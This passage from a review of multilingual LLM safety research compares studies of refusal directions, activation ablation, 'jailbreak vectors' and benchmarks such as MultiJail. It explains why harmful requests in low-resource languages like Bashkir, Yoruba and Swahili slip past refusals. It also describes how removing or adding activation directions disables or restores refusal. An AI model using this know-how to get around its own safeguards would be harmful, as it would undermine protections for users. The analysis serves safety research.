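| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
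| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The correction magnifies noise in languages where compliance was already high. One percentage point of compliance changes Δ by about 0.01 in English, but by 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik. The 95% confidence interval for compliance in Bashkir after ablating the Belarusian direction is 86.9% to 92.1%. This includes the original 87.9%, so ablating that direction may have had no effect in Bashkir. The interval after ablating the English direction starts at 96.5%, so its effect is clear.

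The value of −1.30 can't be noise of this kind, because its interval of 68.4% to 76.1% is far below the starting rate. Ablating the Bashkir direction therefore made the model refuse more Bashkir requests, or at least made WildGuard count more refusals. Perhaps the ablation removed something that helps the model answer in Bashkir, and some of the damaged replies looked like refusals. Ivanova does not examine those replies.

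The asymmetry between English and Bashkir is the most informative result in the table. The English direction eliminates most of the few refusals that occur in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English refusals. As with Yoruba on Gemma, this suggests that there is a single mechanism which requests in the lower-refusal language seldom trigger, and Bashkir prompts are evidently a poor way to find it.

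Ivanova also makes the stronger claim that directions from strongly misaligned languages fail on every target, but her figures for Tajik don't support it. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of 0.63. That is larger than the 0.56 for the Belarusian direction on Tajik prompts, which she counts as successful transfer. In English, the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2%. It had no net effect in Tajik itself, where only about 46 refusals were available to remove. It is odd that the direction worked better in other languages than in its own, and nothing in the experiment explains it. Even the Bashkir direction had some effect in Belarusian. The table supports a weaker claim, that directions from Tajik and Bashkir are much less effective than those from English or Belarusian.

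### Adding the English direction, and looking at other layers

When Ivanova added the English direction instead, compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. She considers this partial effect a general property of strongly misaligned languages, since Wang and colleagues had found something similar in Yoruba.

A drop of nearly 50 points is still a large effect in languages where the model rarely refuses without intervention. The later layers can evidently turn an English refusal signal into a refusal of a Bashkir request at least half the time, and a stronger intervention might make this more frequent. When Aziz and colleagues varied the strength of a similar intervention on Qwen2.5-7B, refusal in low-resource languages peaked at a higher strength than in high-resource ones. Ivanova doesn't report results at different strengths,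 so her 41% and 43% may partly reflect the strength she used.

She took the English and Belarusian directions from layer 30. At that layer, the Belarusian direction is nearly parallel to the English one, while the Bashkir direction has a cosine of about −0.01 with it. Ablating a vector at that angle leaves more than 99.99% of the English direction's length, which is consistent with the ablation having no effect on English refusals. But when she compared directions at every layer and at the last five token positions, Bashkir aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik around layers 20 to 25. She infers that both languages have a signal relevant to refusal at a different depth from English.

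If Ivanova is right, part of the failure to transfer comes from measuring at the wrong layer. An obvious test is to ablate the Bashkir direction taken from, say, layer 37. Ivanova does not report this test or state clearly which layers supplied the Bashkir and Tajik directions in her ablations. Until someone runs it, it is hard to tell a refusal signal that has shifted to another layer from the highest of many noisy cosines.

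All of this evidence comes from one model, as Ivanova acknowledges, so it supports only limited conclusions about the languages themselves. The Yoruba direction transferred better on Gemma than on Llama or Qwen, so the Bashkir direction could well transfer better on a model that refuses more often in Bashkir.

### Directions from prompts the model answers

The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be weak because the model seldom refuses in those languages, which would leave little refusal signal in the difference in means, as suggested for Yoruba. Suppose that each harmful prompt the model refuses carries a refusal signal of length 1, and each one it answers carries none. Suppose also that harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic by a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the refusal signal. In English, where the model refuses about 95% of harmful prompts, the difference in means contains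 0.95 units of refusal and 1 unit of topic, so its cosine with the true refusal direction is 0.69. In Bashkir, where the model refuses about 12%, the difference in means contains 0.12 units of refusal, and the cosine is 0.12. In practice, answered prompts probably carry some refusal signal, so the real decline should be gentler, but the vector measured in Bashkir would still mostly reflect topic.

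The filter that Wang and colleagues used to remove unrefused prompts guards against this, but Ivanova doesn't mention it or say how many prompts passed it. There may have been far fewer than the usual 128. In the extended version of PolyRefuse that Aziz and colleagues describe, each language has 260 harmful training prompts. If the model refused those at the same rate as the test prompts, about 31 would pass the filter in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. So either she applied the filter and the directions were computed from a few dozen unusual prompts, or she didn't and they were computed mainly from prompts that the model answered.

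Either possibility could produce a weak direction even if Bashkir and English refusals work the same way. An easy control that would help separate the two is to compute an English direction from only 31 refused prompts and check whether it still transfers. If it did, sample size would not explain the Bashkir result.

Ablating the vector from Bashkir prompts did not suppress refusal even on Bashkir prompts. It is therefore more accurate to say that the experiment found no refusal direction in the Bashkir data than that it found one that does not transfer. The English direction controls most Bashkir refusals in this model.

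### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues addressed another weakness of the earlier work, its reliance on translated prompts. They built LoDNA, a dataset in four African languages, from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. They translated each question with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the result to give a "literal" prompt. Native speakers on the team then rewrote it as people in their community would naturally phrase it, keeping the harmful intent, to give a "culturally localised" prompt.

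Some of the changes are slight. One English question is a request for help opening a fake bank account. The literal Swahili version uses "akaunti bandia" for "fake account", and the localised version uses the more colloquial "akaunti feki".

The team measured activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16, always at the final token of the prompt. They computed an English direction, r(en), from the difference in means between unsafe and safe English prompts. For each African language they computed a corresponding vector, r(ℓ), from its own harmful and safe prompts. Besides the cosine between the two, they report what they call the signed retained component:

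retained component = ( r(en) · r(ℓ) ) / ( r(en) · r(en) ) × 100%

At 100%, harmful and safe prompts in the other language would be as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0% they would not differ along it, and below 0% their order would be reversed. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama, the numerator is 4.73 and the denominator is 17.32, which gives 27.3%.

The retained component equals the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so it depends on both direction and length. For Swahili, the cosine is 0.46 and the vector is about 59% as long as the English one, which again gives 27%. Even a parallel Swahili vector of that length would score only 59%, so a low retained component does not by itself mean that the vectors point in different directions.

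The results for literal prompts follow, with cosines first and retained components in parentheses.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.46 (27.3%) | −0.15 (−7.4%) | −0.02 (−1.1%) |
| Twi | 0.12 (5.8%) | 0.08 (3.7%) | 0.14 (8.6%) |
| Amharic | −0.15 (−7.4%) | 0.07 (2.1%) | −0.04 (−1.2%) |
| Hausa | −0.03 (−1.6%) | −0.02 (−0.6%) | 0.03 (1.0%) |

Swahili in Llama is the only strong case of alignment. In every other combination the retained component is below 10%, and in six of the twelve it is negative. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these results refute a fully universal, language-independent representation of harm, and that the geometry of safety is mostly language-specific. They limit the claim to the languages they studied and describe their evidence as correlational.

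Localising the prompts changed little. The retained component for Swahili in Llama was 27.7% with localised prompts and 27.3% with literal ones, and the largest shift in any combination was about three percentage points. Literal and localised vectors had cosines of 0.95 or more with each other, but part of that similarity comes from the method, because the team subtracted the same average of safe prompts from both. The paper's argument against universality doesn't depend on culture, since literal translations were already poorly aligned with English.

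### Why the cosines may be low

The safe prompts are a serious problem for this comparison because their source varies by language. In PolyRefuse, the harmless prompts in every language are translations of the same English instructions. Oppong and colleagues instead took the safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a corpus of parallel English and Twi text, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from versions of Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. The Twi vector therefore contrasts harmful questions with text from a translation corpus, while the English vector contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones. Differences of genre, length and phrasing could make the vectors point in different directions even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

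The negative cosines also suggest that the choice of prompts affects the results. If English and Amharic had unrelated representations of harm, their cosine should be close to 0. In Llama it is −0.15, which is much further from 0 than random vectors would typically give. This means that harmful Amharic prompts look less harmful than safe ones along the English direction. A systematic difference between the harmful and safe Amharic prompts seems a more likely cause than a reversed representation of harm. But data sources can't explain all the variation. Hausa and Swahili shared a source for their safe prompts, yet their cosines in Llama are −0.03 and 0.46.

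Aziz and colleagues tested some of the same cases using only translated prompts and got a different result. They used a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages to score prompts in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic. In all six, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, harmful prompts tended to score higher than harmless ones, and the scores distinguished the two groups far better than chance. On Qwen, they measured at the final token, as Oppong and colleagues did, and at layer 15, one layer away from theirs. Yet Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative retained components on Qwen for both languages with literal prompts. The pooled direction may account for some of the disagreement, but the choice of prompts is the more obvious explanation.

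Using a fixed layer and token raises further doubts. Layer 16 is close to the best layer for Qwen, but in Llama, Aziz and colleagues found the most effective directions around layer 10, and Wang and colleagues found them around layer 12. Ivanova's results suggest that the best layer may also differ between languages. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness shows up at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the chat template. If the final token here belongs to the template, a low cosine may only reflect how rarely the models refuse in these languages, and would not be good evidence about how they represent harm.

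Oppong and colleagues do not describe filtering out prompts that the models failed to refuse. They estimated the probability that a model would begin its reply with any of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. On those figures, the vectors come almost entirely from prompts that the models did not refuse. This is acceptable for a claim about harm, because a harmfulness direction does not need refusals, but it causes the same problem as in Bashkir for a claim about the transfer of refusal.

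However, the figures probably understate refusal. When Llama declined the request for a fake bank account, its reply began "Sina uwezo", meaning it was unable to, and a list of stock apologies could easily miss that phrase. It is also hard to say how low 1% is on this measure without a matching figure for English prompts.

Oppong and colleagues also offer weak support for their argument that models understand these requests but fail to connect them to refusal. Their main example is Mistral's reply to a Swahili request for a buyer of stolen goods. They present the reply as coherent and as proof of understanding, but according to the notes beside the example, the model failed to understand the literal version and had limited understanding of the localised one. Amharic outputs were often not real words. They acknowledge that the way models break Amharic into tokens may distort its activations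 before any safety mechanism acts on them.

They also write that no suitable control language exists among models of this size, meaning a moderately resourced language with good safety alignment. Thai and Arabic seem to qualify, since Llama-3.1-8B refused at least 90% of the harmful PolyRefuse requests in both. The same procedure could be run on Arabic, using safe Arabic prompts from a separate dataset. A high cosine for Arabic would make the low values for Hausa much stronger evidence that sharing depends on the language. A low one would show that the procedure misses sharing that ablation has already demonstrated.

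Better-matched prompts give the conclusion some support. Ifebi and colleagues made a harmless version of each of 385 harmful requests by changing only the harmful phrases, then translated both versions. They trained a separate classifier for harm in each language and used its weights to define a harmfulness subspace, a small set of directions rather than a single one. In the lowest-resource tier of languages, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, these subspaces were close to perpendicular to the English one. Differences in genre can't explain that result, but noise might. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than guessing in late layers, and the weights of a classifier that has learned almost nothing point in nearly random directions.

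Ifebi and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts were unusually poorly separated in Swahili for a language in its tier, including in Llama-3.1-8B, where Oppong and colleagues found Swahili well aligned with English. These results are in some tension but could both be true, since the difference between harmful and harmless prompts can point in the same direction as in English and still be small compared with the variation between prompts.

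### The universalist reply

Wang and colleagues can answer most of this by pointing out that their claim covers only safety-aligned languages. Bashkir and Tajik fall outside it in Qwen2.5-14B, and evidence from Oppong and colleagues suggests that most of the four African languages do too in the models they tested. Wang and colleagues had also reported poor transfer from Yoruba, so Ivanova's asymmetry extends a known exception. Her Belarusian results even help their case, because the model complied with a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian and the direction still worked well in English.

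The reply comes close to making the claim true by definition. Researchers need refusals to measure a refusal direction, so if the claim covers only languages in which the model refuses often, a failed measurement in any other language can never count against it. "Universal" is also misleading if a model may lack the property in many of the world's languages.

The claim can still be tested in those languages by taking the direction from a language where it can be measured reliably and trying it on refusals in the weaker language. Ivanova ablated the English direction, which removed 81% of the refusals in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik. This is the best evidence so far that the few refusals in such languages depend on the same direction, although it comes from little more than a hundred prompts on one model. Oppong and colleagues did not run an equivalent test. Ablating the English direction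 while Llama answers LoDNA prompts in Hausa would show whether its refusals there survive, regardless of the cosine similarity between the English and Hausa directions.

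## Why harmful requests succeed in low-resource languages

Qwen2.5-14B refuses few harmful requests in Bashkir, but its refusals there mostly depend on the same direction as in English. The shared direction therefore doesn't explain why so many harmful Bashkir requests succeed. One possible explanation is a recognition failure, in which the model's activations don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in Bashkir, so nothing triggers a refusal. The competing explanation is an action failure, in which the activations do distinguish them but no refusal follows.

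Recognition failures and action failures produce replies that look the same, but they need different fixes. Fixing a recognition failure would require improving how the model represents harm in that language, probably through more training. Fixing an action failure might only require adjusting an existing signal. Wang and colleagues lean towards a recognition failure and Aziz and colleagues argue for an action failure, but their measurements conflict less than their conclusions.

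### How far apart harmful and harmless prompts are

When Wang and colleagues plotted prompts to compare refusal directions, harmful and harmless English prompts formed two distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters were closer together, most visibly on Llama-3.1-8B, and the harmful prompts that a model had answered fell between them. The team concluded that models share a refusal direction across languages but often fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly. According to Aziz and colleagues, Verma and Bharadwaj take a similar view in *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) and attribute the overlap to a weaker understanding of the language.

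To put a number on this, Wang's team used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well data points form clusters. For each prompt, let a be the average distance from its activation to the others in its own group (harmful or harmless), and b the average distance to those in the opposite group. The prompt's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a language is the average over all its prompts. A score near 1 means two tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means that prompts are about as close to the opposite group as to their own. The table shows some of the scores, with the compliance rates for harmful prompts in parentheses.

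| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 (1.9%) | 0.389 (9.6%) | 0.306 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.218 (3.5%) | 0.241 (13.5%) | 0.288 (1.4%) |
| Chinese | 0.227 (11.9%) | 0.196 (14.9%) | 0.283 (3.1%) |
| Thai | 0.241 (10.0%) | 0.214 (21.0%) | 0.276 (4.5%) |
| Korean | 0.253 (29.2%) | 0.223 (23.4%) | 0.287 (7.9%) |
| Yoruba | 0.317 (82.9%) | 0.288 (74.0%) | 0.230 (56.6%) |

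English has the highest score on all three models, and Yoruba, the least safe language, has the lowest on Gemma. These results are consistent with a recognition failure, but Llama's non-English scores are not. Yoruba scores 0.317 on Llama, well above German at 0.218, yet Llama complies with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Across the five non-English languages in the table, higher scores on Llama go with higher compliance, apart from a small reversal between Chinese and Thai. Yoruba also has the second-highest score on Qwen.

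Wang and colleagues explained that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is poorly separated from the harmless one. The silhouette score can still be high in this case because it depends only on the ratio of distances. Suppose that activations are single numbers, with harmless prompts at 0 and 2 and harmful ones at 8 and 10. The prompt at 8 is 2 away from the other harmful prompt and an average of 7 away from the harmless ones, so its score is (7 − 2)/7, or 0.71. The average score over all four prompts is 0.75. If every number is halved, to 0, 1, 4 and 5, the average is still 0.75, although the harmful prompts are now half as far from the harmless ones. The silhouette score therefore doesn't detect a weaker signal when all distances shrink in proportion, and cosine similarity has a similar limitation.

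Ivanova calculated the same score on Qwen2.5-14B and got a more orderly result. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. Compliance rises as the score falls, except that the model complies slightly more often in Tajik than in Bashkir. These scores are the best support for a recognition failure, but they come from one layer of one model, layer 30, and any Bashkir refusal signal may lie in a deeper layer. It is also unclear why Yoruba scores 0.085 on this model and 0.288 on the 7-billion-parameter version, though the two studies may have measured at quite different depths and tokens.

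A model may be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones even when the silhouette score is very low. Suppose that activations within each group vary independently in 5,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the harmful and harmless averages are 10 units apart. Two prompts from the same group are typically √(2 × 5,000) = 100 units apart, and two from opposite groups are √(10,000 + 10²), or about 100.5, units apart. The silhouette score is then about 0.005. But along the line between the two averages, the averages are ten standard deviations apart, so the groups practically never overlap. Real activations do not vary this evenly, but the same thing happens whenever most of the variation concerns topic and grammar, because the silhouette score includes all of that variation, while later layers may respond to a single direction.

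### The jailbreak vector

Wang's team also compared the harmful prompts that a model answered with those it refused. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the refused average from the answered average, calling the result a jailbreak vector. If this vector captures what leads the model to answer some harmful prompts, subtracting it from the activations of answered prompts should make the model refuse them, and adding it to those of refused prompts should make the model answer.

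They ran both tests in German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese. Subtracting the vector from prompts that the models had answered lowered compliance from 100% to 25% or less in all 18 combinations of model and language, and to zero in eight of them. Adding it to refused prompts was less reliable. On Llama, compliance rose from zero to between 21% in Chinese and 100% in Russian, but on Qwen and Gemma it rose only to about 20 to 40%. Some of the subtraction results must rest on few prompts, because the models seldom answer harmful requests in these languages. On the main test set, for example, Gemma complied with only eight prompts in German, or 1.4%.

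The prompts in both groups are harmful, so the vector mostly represents whether the model refuses, although Wang and colleagues present the result as further evidence about the structure of harmful and harmless prompts. The vector may also partly represent how harmful a prompt is, if the models tended to answer the milder requests. The test shows that answered prompts are close to the region where the model refuses, and that moving them there makes it refuse. This fits an action failure at least as well as a recognition failure.

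The team accepts part of this point. They measured at the layer where refusal forms, and they describe their analysis as "downstream" of the step in which the model detects harm. A blurred boundary at that layer could mean that the model never detected the harm, or that it did so earlier but passed on too little of the signal. The published tests of the jailbreak vector also omit Yoruba, the language in which most harmful requests succeed.

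### Harmful prompts that score high and still get answers

Aziz and colleagues tried to separate the two failures directly. They added nine languages to PolyRefuse and grouped all 23 by their share of pages in Common Crawl. The ten high-resource languages each have more than 1%, and the seven medium-resource languages, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi, each have between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows how often each model refused harmful prompts, with refusals of harmless prompts in parentheses.

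| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 85.6% (0.9%) | 94.5% (1.7%) | 83.5% (0.6%) | 87.9% (1.1%) |
| Medium-resource | 74.4% (2.5%) | 92.5% (1.6%) | 69.8% (1.1%) | 78.9% (1.7%) |
| Low-resource | 28.8% (13.5%) | 70.3% (10.1%) | 32.5% (5.9%) | 43.9% (9.8%) |

Refusal rates vary widely between models and languages, which the averages don't show. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, more than Llama did in German (81.3%), while Qwen refused only 4.4% in Amharic.

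GPT-4o-mini classified which replies were refusals. It agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 replies in the low-resource languages. Most of its errors were replies that it wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates there are probably a little lower. Replacing it with Qwen3Guard, a classifier that covers four of these languages, changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful prompts in those four by less than four percentage points, so the large drop in low-resource languages is not an artefact of one judge. The choice of judge matters much more in some medium-resource languages. In Korean, GPT-4o-mini put Llama's refusal rate at 50.5%, while PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, put it at 95.6%.

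The team computed a direction by difference in means from all ten high-resource languages together. Ablating it around the middle layers cut refusal in those languages to almost nothing on Qwen and to less than 15% on Gemma and Llama, so refusal there depends on it. They then defined each prompt's harmfulness score as the dot product of this direction with the activation at the prompt's final token, and tested whether the score would still separate harmful from harmless prompts in languages that had not contributed to the direction.

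They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but refusal may also depend on their size. The invented scores below illustrate this for a model that refuses any prompt scoring above 6.5.

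| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Low-resource language | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 of 4 |

In both languages, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but in the low-resource language all the harmful prompts score below the refusal threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 in that language would separate the two groups. Adding 2 to every score would instead produce two refusals, and adding 4 would cause the model to refuse all four harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. If the highest harmless score were 3.5 instead of 2, one of the 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts would be in the wrong order, and the AUC would be 15/16, or 0.94.

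The real scores had much the same pattern. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance even for the weakest combinations of model and low-resource language. In several cases, a model refused few harmful prompts even though the scores separated them well from harmless ones. On all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models still represent harm in low-resource languages, but that fewer prompts score high enough for the models to refuse them.

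Their intervention supports this reading. When the team added the direction in increasing amounts, refusal recovered in many low-resource settings, but it peaked at larger amounts than in high-resource languages, as the shift in scores would predict. Some prompts still got answers after the addition. In a separate check, the team moved the threshold using one or two labelled examples of each kind from the target language. This often made the score a better classifier, which also suggests that the boundary had moved.

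### How much a shifted threshold can explain

An AUC of 0.85 leaves considerable overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a model with its threshold midway between the two averages would answer about 23% of harmful requests and refuse about 23% of harmless ones. To refuse 88% of harmful requests, roughly the rate in high-resource languages, it would have to refuse 39% of harmless ones too. With an AUC of 0.95, it would have to refuse only about 12% of them. A better threshold could therefore repair most failures in languages where the scores barely overlap. In other languages, the model would also need to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, as we would expect if it fails to recognize some requests as harmful.

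The separation may also look better than it is because the harmful and harmless prompts in PolyRefuse differ in topic. A model could score them differently without representing that one request is dangerous and the other is not. With the closely matched prompts of Ifebi and colleagues, classifiers did little better than guessing in late layers in Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz's team also tested classifiers based on their directions on two other sets of harmful prompts, and the Gemma classifiers reached a balanced accuracy above 0.9 on both. But the harmless prompts still came from PolyRefuse, so a difference in topic could have helped there too. Nobody has yet reported the AUC of the high-resource direction on closely matched pairs in these six languages, which would be a much harder test of whether the models recognise harm.

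Some of the failures may occur because the model doesn't understand the request, rather than because of a safety problem. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count a garbled or irrelevant reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined, so a nonsensical answer in Amharic raises the apparent failure rate as much as usable instructions do. Before any intervention, the three models scored between 23% and 35% on Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, in the four low-resource languages it covers. Guessing would give about 25%, since each question has four options. The scores could reflect poor comprehension or a test format that suited the models badly.

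The refusals of harmless prompts also complicate the claim that the models fail selectively, answering harmful requests while treating harmless ones normally. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% and 39.8%. Its behaviour in these two languages hardly depends on whether the request is harmful, even though its activations still carry some information about harmfulness. Gemma refused much more selectively in Swahili, at 86.2% and 1.0%, but because it refused most harmful prompts, there is little failure to explain.

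Much of the two teams' evidence is consistent. Both found that harmful prompts move closer to harmless ones in low-resource languages. If the scores of harmful prompts fall while those of harmless prompts stay the same, there is both a downward shift and poorer separation. This would also explain the odd result for Yoruba on Llama, because the silhouette score can stay fairly high while harmful prompts move out of the range that produces refusals. Both teams restored many refusals by changing activations, so the later layers can still act on a stronger signal.

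The two explanations, that the model fails to recognize harm and that it recognizes harm but fails to act on it, differ over how much information about harm the model retains. Aziz and colleagues have good evidence against the strongest form of the first, in which the model represents no difference between the harmful and harmless prompts they tested. Their title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, claims more than this. In the paper, they attribute the gaps in the three models they studied more to a failure to act than to a missing representation of harm, and they allow that some settings may need new representations. On current evidence, weak recognition and failure to act probably both contribute, in proportions that vary by model and language.

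### What replies from closed models add

Outside researchers can study closed commercial models only through their replies. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe reply.

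They used MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts in ten languages that Deng and colleagues built for their early study of the problem. The 61 model configurations came from 16 base models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most of these ran under several sampling settings, which control how random the output is. With ten replies to every prompt in every language, the total came to 1.9 million, which GPT-5.2 graded. For prompt i, model configuration j and language L, the probability of a safe reply is

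P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is β, while γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole. What remains is τ, the extra difficulty of that particular prompt in that language, which Zhang's team calls the cross-lingual safety gap. The factor α reflects how sharply a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

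For example, if a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 88%. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the chance falls to 82%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in that language, with τ = 1, it falls to 62%. To distinguish γ from τ, the team chose 40 prompts as fixed points because they behaved similarly in every language.

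After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, they found that 44% of the other 275 prompts were still harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the remaining seven languages, the share ranged from 17 to 27%. The prompts with the largest gaps more often concerned physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, than abstract harms such as discrimination. A uniform shift below the refusal threshold would appear mainly in γ, while a failure to recognise particular requests should appear in τ. The sizeable τ values suggest that a uniform shift does not fully explain the gaps. However, these parameters are only loosely linked to the two mechanisms, because item response theory models replies, not the activations behind them.

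Another result fits the idea of a threshold better. In low-resource languages, the ten replies to the same prompt were more often a mix of safe and unsafe, as one would expect if more prompts lay close to the point where the model switches between refusing and answering.

Poor translation explains little of the gap, about 1% of the variation in τ, but it does explain some extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which a model has no reason to refuse. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from misusing the user's credit card. The benchmark counts refusing such a prompt as safe, although refusing it is a mistake.

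Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Each model appears under several sampling settings, so these are far fewer than 22 independent cases. Grok had the largest difference, with an average failure rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often showed the expected pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

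A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it misunderstands the question, so Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's replies for misunderstanding. Only 2.2% showed any, and correcting for them changed failure rates by less than one percentage point. They also found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a separate benchmark, where eight Grok configurations no longer showed it and eight GPT configurations now did. Some models appear less safe in English, but which ones depends partly on the prompts.

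Neither a recognition failure nor an action failure predicts this reversal. A model that refuses in Bengali and complies in English evidently recognises the harm in Bengali and can act on it. Its English training may put more weight on being helpful. Zhang's team considers that possibility but does not explain the mechanism, and nobody outside the companies can test it because they lack access to the model's activations.

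### How large the gap is now

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of national-security prompts in English and Korean, also reports new MultiJail results for 13 models, most of them from 2025 or later. The models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of prompts in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% of those in the high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The difference of 2.3 percentage points was not statistically significant.

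Three models account for the whole difference. The gap was 17.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 9.4 for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. The average gap across the other ten models was slightly below zero. GPT-5.2 and two Claude models had gaps of less than half a point. The paper states that the gap is within one point for every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it reports a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

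The paper describes the gap as "largely closed", which is fair for these commercial models on these prompts but too optimistic for other languages and for small open models. Gemma-2-9B had a gap of only 0.7 points in this test, but in the study by Aziz and colleagues its refusal rate was 24 points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The corresponding gaps for Llama-3.1-8B were 17 and 51 points. The choice of languages explains part of the difference between the results, since MultiJail has no Amharic, Burmese or Khmer. But Llama's refusal rate in Swahili, which is in both benchmarks, was still 45 points below its high-resource average. The measures also differ, since a garbled reply is not a refusal but may not be unsafe either.

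The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* supports the finding that English is not always the safest language. Across 14 models, scores for harmful content were about 10 percentage points lower in Korean than in English. Korean replies were about half as long, which could lower the scores, but the pattern held when graders only classified each reply as harmful or not. When the researchers replaced the elaborate prompts with direct requests, closed models remained safer in Korean than in English, but open models became less safe in Korean. PolyRefuse also uses direct requests to open models, so its results may not apply to elaborate prompts or closed models.

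There is much less evidence about the most dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, reports that evaluations of advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. It warns that attackers also work in other languages, and that a model that is safe in English may not be safe in those languages. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, 389 of the 1,235 prompts concern these weapons or explosives, but they are only in English and Korean.

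## Carrying refusal from one language to another

The competing accounts of multilingual refusal imply different repairs. Wang and colleagues argue that safety-aligned languages share one refusal direction, but they blame the failures on poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. Taking the direction from English and adding it to every prompt in a language where the model refuses too little would not improve that separation. On their account, the model would start refusing harmless requests too, and a proper repair would probably need more training. Aziz and colleagues think the existing separation is often good enough, so a few labelled examples should be enough to set the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

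Ivanova's results suggest that repairing refusal in one language should use a direction taken from another language in which the model already refuses fairly often. If models represented harm separately in each language, as Oppong and colleagues suggest, this would fail and every language would need its own data.

Aziz and colleagues measure selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. They subtract the harmless refusals because a model that refuses everything in Yoruba would otherwise get a perfect score. A model that refuses 90% of both has a selectivity of 0, the same as a model that never refuses. Without any repair, their three models average a selectivity of about 87 in high-resource languages and 34 in low-resource ones.

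### Steering according to a classifier

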